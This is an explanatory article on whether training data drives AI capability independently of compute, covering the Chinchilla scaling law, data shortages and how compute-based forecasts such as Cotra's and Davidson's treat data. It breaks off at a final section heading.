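# Training data as an independent driver of AI capability: the objection to compute-based forecasts

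## What does it mean to call data an independent driver of AI capability?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts a model until it predicts text well. Training requires computation, meaning arithmetic on specialised chips, and data, mostly text. Many forecasts of AI progress are based on computation. Forecasters estimate how fast developers are increasing it, multiply by an allowance for better methods, and project future capability from the product, which they call effective compute.

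Critics object that compute-based forecasts leave out data. A better dataset can improve a model without any extra compute, and a shortage of useful data could limit how much extra compute helps. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about words, because people mean several different things when they call data an "independent" driver of progress.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength that training can change. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and large models have billions or trillions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that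 would have improved the prediction.

Researchers measure this work in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a short rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. An appendix to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains the 6. Predicting a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to update the parameters then takes about 4 more.

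Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is a convenient example because its developers published everything. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report 6.74 × 10²⁴ in *Apertus*, about 7% higher. The main training run took around 6 million hours of chip time.

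Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N means the active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI. The rule gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the figure for Apertus, although Trinity Large is larger and trained on more text.

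This formula already includes data, but only as the number of tokens processed. If a developer runs through the same trillion tokens twice, D is two trillion. C doesn't depend on what the text contains, so training a model on a trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks.

### Stages of training, and how researchers score the result

Developers train AI models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as the stage that needs the most data and compute. Over weeks or months, the model learns broad knowledge from a huge and varied body of text. Post-training then adapts it for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software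 makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The report describes post-training as needing moderate compute and a great deal of human labour, though synthetic data (training data that a model writes or rewrites) is reducing the labour.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open models. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining and had 37.5 billion unique tokens for post-training. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 are 5.93 trillion and 45 billion. Token counts are a poor measure of how much each stage's data matters, because the safety report's experts find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

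Reinforcement learning also makes compute and data harder to separate, because the model uses compute to write much of its own training text. The developer supplies tasks and a grader, and the model generates attempts at the tasks. This also changes how training compute is calculated. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of an attempt: 2 to write it, 2 to run a reference copy of the model over it for comparison, and 6 for the training update.

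Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. MMLU, a common one, consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. Benchmark scores stand in for capability throughout the debate about data, but imperfectly, since strong results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

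If a team trains a series of models with more and more compute and plots their scores, the scores rise along a curve. A better method moves the curve to the left, so each score takes less compute to reach. The size of that shift, called the compute multiplier, is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one's result. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a 2x multiplier that lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million.

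An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as actual training compute times a multiplier. It counts better data among the things that can shift the curve relating training compute to capability.

Suppose a team trained a 50-billion-parameter model last year on 10 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored 60% on some benchmark. This year the team removes the junk from its dataset and adds better text, but keeps the same architecture and training code. The new model reaches 60% after only 3.3 trillion tokens, or 10²⁴ FLOP, so the multiplier is 3. If the team now spends the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the new dataset, it has 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, measured against last year, and a forecaster would expect a correspondingly higher score. The better data has tripled effective compute without any change to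 the algorithms.

Forecasters have usually called gains like this "algorithmic progress". The Epoch AI essay calls that label probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data. The wording matters because a reader who sees "algorithmic progress of 3x a year" will think of researchers inventing techniques and ask whether they can keep doing so. If much of the 3x came from better text, the question to ask is whether more such text is available.

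Measuring a multiplier takes many training runs. The study *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, trained models on the old and new datasets at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and drew a curve of benchmark scores for each dataset. For a given score on the old curve, the multiplier is the old budget divided by the smallest budget at which the new curve reaches that score. The researchers had to use benchmark scores instead of the more usual measure, prediction error on a fixed text, because the datasets differed.

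A multiplier can change with the scale of training, since the two curves need not be parallel, and with the benchmark. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, also complicates the measurement. A distilled model may reach a given score with very little compute, but only because somebody already trained the model it learned from, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used for that. As the Epoch AI essay points out, a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to exceed the capabilities that run produced, although effective compute suggests that it could.

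### Quantity, quality and coverage

"More data" and "better data" are imprecise. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses a more careful division, which it credits to Herbie Bradley.

*Quantity* means more of the kind of data a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles. *Quality* means data that teaches the same skills but demonstrates them better, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or the same web text with the worst pages filtered out. *Coverage* means data that teaches knowledge and skills the dataset lacks altogether. In Forethought's example, a model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one, which are what it would have to learn.

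Whether new data adds coverage or quantity depends on what the model has already been trained on. Bengali text adds coverage for a model trained on none and quantity for a model trained on a little. In FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text in languages other than English, DatologyAI counted about 39 billion tokens of Bengali and roughly a trillion of Russian.

Only quantity appears in C ≈ 6ND. Quality can be expressed through the compute multiplier, as in the invented example above, but coverage is hard to express that way. If nothing in the old dataset could teach a skill, no amount of extra training on that dataset would reach the new model's score, so the multiplier for that skill has no finite value. On a broad benchmark, a gain in coverage can go undetected or even look like a loss. This happened in the Patel study with the Pile, a dataset from 22 sources that include medical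 papers, program code, legal opinions and patents. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an older and far smaller set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers attribute this to their tests, which were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, on which patents and code give little help.

### The objection contains three claims

The objection to compute-based forecasts has three parts, though people tend to state it as a single claim. Each part could be true or false independently of the others.

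- Forecasts let data grow automatically. They contain no separate quantity for it, so whatever data the extra compute requires is assumed to turn up.
- Better or new data raises capability at fixed FLOP.
- A shortage of data would separate compute from progress: developers would go on adding chips, and capability would stop keeping pace.

The claim about forecasts can be checked by reading their equations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, acknowledges that its model "implicitly assumes" that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Tying data to algorithms is the same kind of shortcut as tying it to compute.

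A forecast that takes the shortcut can still be right. Suppose better data has been worth a steady doubling of effective compute every year. A forecaster who extends the past trend in software progress has then included data without naming it, and the forecast will hold for as long as the doubling continues. It will be wrong if the pace of data improvement changes. Improvement might slow down because most of the datasets in the Patel study were selected from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by choosing more carefully from one archive. It might also speed up if somebody finds a cheap way to produce good data, and the forecast would then be too cautious.

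Developers could run out of text even if all of it were equally useful, so a shortage doesn't depend on quality having mattered in the past.

### Three meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" can mean three things, and different evidence bears on each. It can mean that changing the data changes results while compute stays fixed, that a developer cannot get more data simply by using more compute, or that data grows at its own rate.

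To show that data has an effect at fixed compute, researchers need an experiment in which only the text changes. DatologyAI ran such an experiment, training models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Every run had identical training settings and used about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. When the company curated only the English half, scores in the other language rose by an average of 3.9% in relative terms. When it also curated the other half, with methods fitted to that language, the gain was up to 16.9%. DatologyAI sells data curation and has an interest in such results, but the baseline was strong because the "uncurated" text came from public collections that their makers had already filtered heavily.

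The same experiment leaves open whether compute can produce the data a model needs. DatologyAI used models to filter the text and rephrase some of it, and the 6ND figure for the final run doesn't include that computation. One could therefore fairly argue that compute did produce the better dataset. Settling the question would require knowing whether models trained on machine-made text match those trained on human text, and how much computation the machine-made text took. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a lack of real data in pretraining. Payments to people are also evidence on this question. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples. OpenAI had no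 lack of chips, so it presumably paid the bankers because chips alone would not produce what they knew, or would cost more to do so.

Expensive data can still grow quickly, so evidence about cost does not establish a separate growth rate. Establishing one requires figures over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. If developers split each increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the rule C ≈ 6ND implies that tokens must grow by a factor of the square root of 5, about 2.2x, each year. Researchers could check token counts against that number, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their datasets, and quality and coverage have no agreed unit. Even a perfect match in the past would prove little about the future, because developers may have kept pace only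 by using a large stock of previously unused web text.

The claim about a shortage requires both of the last two meanings. Data has to fall behind compute, and compute has to be unable to produce a substitute. Forethought accepts that better data has probably accounted for much of the measured progress in software, and agrees that improving data will get harder once models surpass the human experts they learn from. But it expects data shortages to slow AI progress rather than stop it, because models could make better training data themselves through reinforcement learning and by thinking for longer about each example. Forethought and the pessimists disagree about whether compute can produce the data that models will need. Experiments at fixed compute don't test this, however large the effect of data they measure.

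## How do scaling laws connect data with compute?

Forecasters who track only compute are relying on a regularity known as a scaling law. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. The most influential one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it:

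L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue, so E is above zero.
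- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on a limited amount of text.

Both penalties shrink as power laws, so each doubling of parameters or data removes the same proportion of the corresponding penalty. If α is 0.35, going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion removes about 21% of the parameter penalty, and so does going from 100 billion to 200 billion. The formula adds the two penalties, so extra parameters do not reduce the data penalty.

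### A mistake in the original constants

The constants in wide use for two years were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 runs from a published graph, using the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. Their version is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit had a data exponent of 0.2849 instead of 0.3658. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that a badly chosen setting had made their fitting software stop before it reached the best answer. The same fault made the margins of error too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The fault also explained why the original formula gave a ratio of around 70 tokens per parameter, when Chinchilla itself had used 20, in line with the team's two other methods. The corrected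 formula gives about 20.

The new constants are still uncertain. Both exponents have a standard error of about 0.02, and B, at 2,085, has one of 1,293.

### Why tokens rise in step with compute

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text, because training compute is C ≈ 6ND. Doubling the parameters halves the tokens the budget can cover. Replacing D with C/(6N) turns the law into a function of N alone:

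L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the compute-optimal split:

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

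where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With the corrected constants, a is 0.513, b is 0.487 and G is about 0.12. If α and β were equal, both a and b would be exactly one half, and tokens and parameters would each grow with the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies this near-equality as the reason the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for 10.6 times the parameters and 9.4 times the tokens.

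Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea on the compute budget used to train Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the corrected law, the best split for that budget is 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses constants fitted to a different web dataset, C4, and gets almost the same split, with 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

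The result overturned earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Under that rule, data would have mattered much less to the growth of AI.

Putting the best split back into the corrected law gives a formula with compute as its only input:

L ≈ 1.817 + 2,710/C^0.1783

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above 1.817. This relationship is the technical justification for forecasting from compute alone. The formula no longer includes a data term because it is derived on the assumption that a developer can always get the optimal number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that the optimum for a model with 10 trillion parameters would be 216 trillion tokens.

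In practice, developers often use even more text than the optimum. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it, so developers train small models for longer. Apertus, the Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. For the same compute, the corrected law recommends about 246 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens. Apertus used 3.5 times as much text as the optimum, which raised its loss by an estimated 0.01 only.

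### What happens when the text stops growing

Suppose that a developer can get only 15 trillion tokens and trains a model on each token once. (Repeating the same text several times stretches the supply, up to a point.) Until compute reaches about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit makes no difference, because the best split of compute between parameters and tokens uses fewer than 15 trillion tokens. Beyond that, the only way to use more compute under C = 6ND is to add parameters.

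The data penalty then stays at 2085.43/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658 = 0.0316. The table compares this developer with one who has unlimited text. Its last column gives the compute the second developer would need to match the first developer's loss.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best split with unlimited text | Loss | Parameters if capped at 15 trillion tokens | Loss | Equivalent compute with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
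| 10²⁵ | 0.3 trillion parameters, 5 trillion tokens | 1.9117 | cap not reached | 1.9117 | 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 1.8588 | 11 trillion | 1.8628 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁸ | 11 trillion parameters, 155 trillion tokens | 1.8448 | 111 trillion | 1.8551 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁹ | 35 trillion parameters, 475 trillion tokens | 1.8355 | 1,111 trillion | 1.8516 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
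| No limit | no limit | 1.8172 | no limit | 1.8488 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |

Capping the training data at 15 trillion tokens wastes 40% of the compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, which a developer might barely notice, but 97% at 10²⁹. This hundredfold increase in compute therefore raises the capped developer's effective compute only about fivefold. Even an infinitely large model trained on those tokens could not get its loss below 1.8488, which a model trained with 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and enough text would match.

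These figures illustrate how the law works, but they are poor predictions of actual losses. The largest model in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and the table goes tens of thousands of times beyond that. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs, used it to predict the losses of larger ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and larger runs widened.

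The floor also depends on the shape of the formula. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, prefer a version in which the two penalties interact:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

Here too, a penalty of (B/D)^β remains even with unlimited parameters, so there is still a floor. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula for coupling parameters and data. When the formula was fitted to a restricted set of runs, its error on predictions far from those runs was about a sixth of Chinchilla's, but with a fuller set of runs the two errors were nearly equal.

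*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fits a flexible formula called the Farseer law, in which the effect of extra data changes with model size. With the dataset held fixed, the fitted formula's predicted loss approaches zero as parameters increase. That can't be right for real code, which contains names and comments that nobody could predict, so the formula must fail somewhere beyond the experiments, whose fitted runs stopped at 3.8 billion parameters. But it fits the measured runs slightly better than the Chinchilla formula does, so good fits at small scale cannot establish how soon a shortage of text would start to limit performance.

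### The constants belong to a dataset

Everything so far has used one set of constants, which describes models trained on MassiveText, the collection Hoffmann's team used. Other datasets give other constants, as these fits of the same formula show:

| Training text | E | α | β | Growth in optimal tokens for 100x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveText (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 9x |
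| FineWeb, general web pages (Brandfonbrener and colleagues) | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 10x |
| ProofPile 2, mathematical text (Brandfonbrener and colleagues) | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 12x |
| StarCoder, program code (Brandfonbrener and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 13x |
| GitHub code (Luo and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 17x |

Code has a low E because its strict syntax makes it easy to predict, so the values of E do not rank data by quality. The two figures for code differ partly because the teams measured loss on different text.

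Luo and colleagues trained three code models with the same compute, 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP, but different amounts of data per parameter. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150, and 0.2585 at 424. They attribute the need for so much data to repetition in code, because a model soon learns the common patterns and then needs much more data to encounter anything new.

Better text, by contrast, seems to lower the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The developers of DeepSeek LLM, a Chinese open model, found this in 2024, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. A developer with better text should therefore spend more of any extra compute on parameters. Redundant text can also make a model perform worse than the scaling law predicts. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues studied more than 400 models and found that gains slowed mainly because of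 redundant text and a poor split between parameters and tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much the best split of compute between model size and training tokens depends on the dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets, including pure code and pure English, and found that the best model size for a given budget was roughly the same for all of them. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026) reports large differences. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues made 23 datasets from the same web archive by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a model rewrite pages, and trained more than 2,000 models on them. For a budget of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182 among the filtered datasets they compared. When compute increased a hundredfold, the best number of tokens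 became 11 times as large with one filter and 25 times as large with another.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the teams measured. Brandfonbrener's comparison of model sizes used each model's loss on the kind of text it had trained on. Ardalani's team measured loss on other kinds of text, such as legal opinions, emails and medical papers, so a filter could change the result by making the training text more or less like the test text. The figure of 182 is also a projection to a compute budget about 4,000 times the largest in their experiments, and at that distance a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. The finding that filters change the exponents at all is more secure because it relies much less on projection, and it is enough to undermine the idea that tokens must always grow with the square root of compute.

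A simpler way to include quality is to treat it as a multiplier on quantity. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) corrupted training text to different degrees and found that only the data penalty changed, so cleaner text could substitute for more text at a fixed model size. Ardalani and colleagues, however, found that real filtering changed every constant, often in conflicting directions, and that the best dataset at small scale could be worse than another at a larger scale. The simpler formula probably worked so well because random corruption is much easier to describe mathematically than the differences between actual web pages.

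### Data and the relation between losses

A model's loss on general web text is useful mainly for predicting how it will do on other tasks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines that relationship. They plotted loss on web text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training). For models trained on the same dataset, the points fell along a single smooth curve.

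They then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the pretraining data produced a new curve. Larger models and longer training moved the points down the existing curve, as expected, but didn't shift it. Changing the optimiser settings or the way software splits text into tokens made little difference. Even replacing the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a very different design called Mamba had little effect.

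Two developers with the same loss on web text can therefore get different results on the questions they care about, mostly because their data differs. Architecture still matters, because a better one can reach a given point on the curve with less compute. Most of the models in the experiment were also small, and those the team trained itself had around 400 million parameters.

### Can careful selection beat a power law?

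Under a power law, error falls slowly as data grows. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, note that reducing a model's error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. They argue that this happens because examples are picked at random. After a model has trained on a million examples, most new ones repeat what it has already learned.

The theory concerns a perceptron, a very simple classifier. With random examples, its error follows a power law, falling in proportion to one over the number of examples. If the examples are ranked by difficulty and only the hardest are kept, each one still adds information, and the error can fall exponentially. This requires discarding a larger share as the collection grows, and when data is scarce it is better to keep the easy examples. The ranking must also be very accurate. If it is moderately inaccurate, discarding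 more than about half of a large collection doesn't help, and the power law returns.

Sorscher and colleagues saw faster-than-power-law improvement in experiments on image classifiers, but on ImageNet, a large and already carefully curated image collection, their low-compute ranking method could remove only about 20% of the pictures without hurting performance. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the claim that pruning can beat the power law. It argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, which is the range where they would need to work to beat it.

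Data selection remains mostly unproven for language models. Even if it worked perfectly, it would help less with a data shortage than it first appears to. The error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept only if the developer keeps an ever smaller share of an ever larger collection. Selection saves compute, but a developer who has run out of new text can't keep enlarging that collection.

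### Deriving the exponent from the text itself

Until recently, the exponents were known only from experiments. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text, without fitting any constants to the training results.

The statistical connection between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, falling roughly as n^−δ at a distance of n tokens. A model can learn from this connection only if it stands out from random noise, which is about 1/√P with P training tokens. Setting the two equal gives the furthest distance at which the model can use earlier text. This distance grows as P^(1/(2δ)), so more data lets a model use longer contexts.

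The other property is how much that context helps. When a reader knows the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount that falls as n^−γ. Substituting the usable distance for n gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2δ)).

The team measured γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written children's stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the learning curves of models trained from scratch on each dataset. Different transformer designs gave consistent values of γ, which fits Mayilvahanan's finding that architecture matters little.

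If the theory holds for large models, the rate at which extra text helps is a property of the text, and more chips cannot change it. The theory has not yet been tested at anything near the scale of a commercial model. It also assumes that data is the only constraint and that the model quickly learns whatever is within its usable distance. It does not yet explain the effects of curation. Ardalani and colleagues compared their results with two older theories of where exponents come from, and neither consistently predicted the effect of a filter.

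### What prediction loss leaves out

The law predicts loss, while forecasters want to predict capability. The two are related, and even a small change in loss can matter. The corrected law predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 0.026, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. With unlimited compute, the table's cap of 15 trillion tokens would raise loss by slightly more, 0.0316, but nobody can say how much the same difference would affect the capability of a far stronger model.

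A model's loss can also improve without the model gaining a useful skill. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, one Mamba model's loss on a set of hard science questions fell along a smooth curve, but its answers were never better than guessing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had similar trouble predicting accuracy on individual benchmarks, because models score at chance until their loss falls below some threshold. Loss on the correct answer predicted accuracy much better than loss on the training text did.

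An average over all tokens also hides gaps in coverage. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models trained on ordinary web pages, each further gain in predicting those pages brought a smaller gain in predicting code. Their projections suggested that even unlimited training on one dataset would leave a model well short of what it could achieve by training directly on the other. A compute-based forecast could therefore be right about the loss on web text and still be wrong about programming.

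The Chinchilla law covers only pretraining. It has no term for post-training, including reinforcement learning, or for the extra computation a model uses when it thinks longer about a problem. A floor in pretraining loss would limit the model those later stages start from, but the law cannot predict how much they could improve its performance.

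## What do compute-based forecasts assume about data?

The compute-only form of the scaling law assumes that developers can always get as much text as the best split of compute between model size and training data requires. Critics say that forecasters make the same assumption when predicting how soon AI will reach some level of ability, and they are largely right. None of the four best-known forecasting models includes an estimate of how much data developers will be able to get, though the models differ in what they use instead.

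### Biological anchors: data counted as compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimates start from biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain. For the family of estimates that Cotra trusted most, the formula is:

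Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the amount of experience that would take a person one second.
- H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience make up one data point.
- K·P^α is the number of data points a model with P parameters needs. It is a scaling law for data, with K and α estimated from earlier experiments.

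The horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write passable English gets useful feedback on almost every word, so H is about a second or less. For a customer service call, H is a few minutes at most. Skills whose results appear only after years, such as running a long project, might need a horizon of years.

Cotra's central values were 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. These gave a median requirement of 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, even 10³¹ FLOP represents roughly 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of experience, or 32 million years. A person reading four words a second, which Cotra gives as an average speed, would read 4 × 10¹⁵ words in that time. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than a two-hundredth as many.

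Another anchor in the same report assumes that AI could learn as efficiently as a person. Tom Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* quotes the calculation that a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, up to about age 32, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a ten-millionth of 10³¹ FLOP. The larger figure for F explains a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a million comes from the amount of experience, so an assumption about data accounts for most of the difference between two of Cotra's compute estimates.

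Data matters a great deal in this forecast, but only because training on more data takes more compute. The formula gives the amount of data a model requires, and Cotra assumes that developers will have it. According to Epoch AI's summary of the framework, Cotra also set aside 10% of the probability for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low. That 10% also covers only the need for more compute, not a shortage of data.

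In the final part of the report, Cotra considers whether AI might be held back by a lack of data or training environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model practises tasks. Much of the discussion concerns the compute needed to run environments. For text, code, images and video, this is negligible next to the compute needed to run the model, and Cotra thought, without much confidence, that such material would probably be enough. This argument leaves open who will build the environments and how long that will take.

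Cotra turned the compute requirement into a date by assuming that better algorithms would reduce it at a steady rate while higher spending and cheaper chips made training runs larger. In the forecast, transformative AI becomes possible once training runs are large enough to meet the requirement. Better data could bring that date forward only if a forecaster counted it as an algorithmic improvement.

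### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built on Cotra's work to answer a different question. Once AI can readily automate 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, how long will it be before AI can automate all of it? The report, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, uses this equation:

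Effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" here means the quality of algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and take around eight years to increase 10,000-fold. When Davidson let AI do a growing share of the research and varied the other assumptions over 10,000 simulations, the median time was about three years.

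In the model, research spending improves chips and algorithms, and AI raises economic output, which pays for still more chips. The equations in *Takeoff speeds report* add each year's chip production to the world's existing stock of computing capacity, but they include no similar total for text. If the whole 10,000-fold increase came from physical compute, the corrected Chinchilla law would require about 90 times as many tokens, and the model includes no check on whether those tokens exist.

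Davidson lists data and environments among the things the Open Philanthropy report leaves out, and notes that takeoff could be slower if they take a long time to increase, or faster if they can be increased quickly. Davidson also sketches a way to account for data, a "FLOP-data gap" that developers could cross with more compute or better data.

Suppose a 10,000-fold gap, or four tenfold steps, is crossed at half a step a year. That would take eight years. If a new source of data supplied one step immediately, it would take six years, and if scarce data slowed progress to 0.4 steps a year, it would take ten. Davidson warned that some of the equations for compute would not apply to data, because the amount of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

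Davidson's personal forecast partly allows for the omission. It generally has takeoff lasting about 30% longer than in the simulations, partly because of delays in deploying AI and the work of gathering data. The median for the general economy stayed at about three years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. The published figures do not show how much of the difference is due to data.

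Data also influenced the size of the gap. In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson noted that humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and suggested that tripling a model's size might therefore be enough to go from partial to full automation. Under Chinchilla scaling, the larger model would also get three times as much data, whereas humans spend at most twice as long learning as chimpanzees do. Davidson concluded that a model might gain more from tripling in size than our ancestors did. This argument for a small gap depends on the extra data being available.

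The same post gives a reason to expect a large gap: AI will probably master some tasks long before others, partly because some have plenty of training data. A shortage of data for the harder tasks would widen the gap. But once Davidson has chosen the gap's size, AI crosses it in the model through compute and algorithms alone.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, sets its compute requirement in the same way as Cotra, then models how research effort, including work done by AI, improves software efficiency. Data is again not a separate variable, so better data can affect the forecast only through the rate at which software improves. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034.

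### The AI Futures Model: data tied to algorithms

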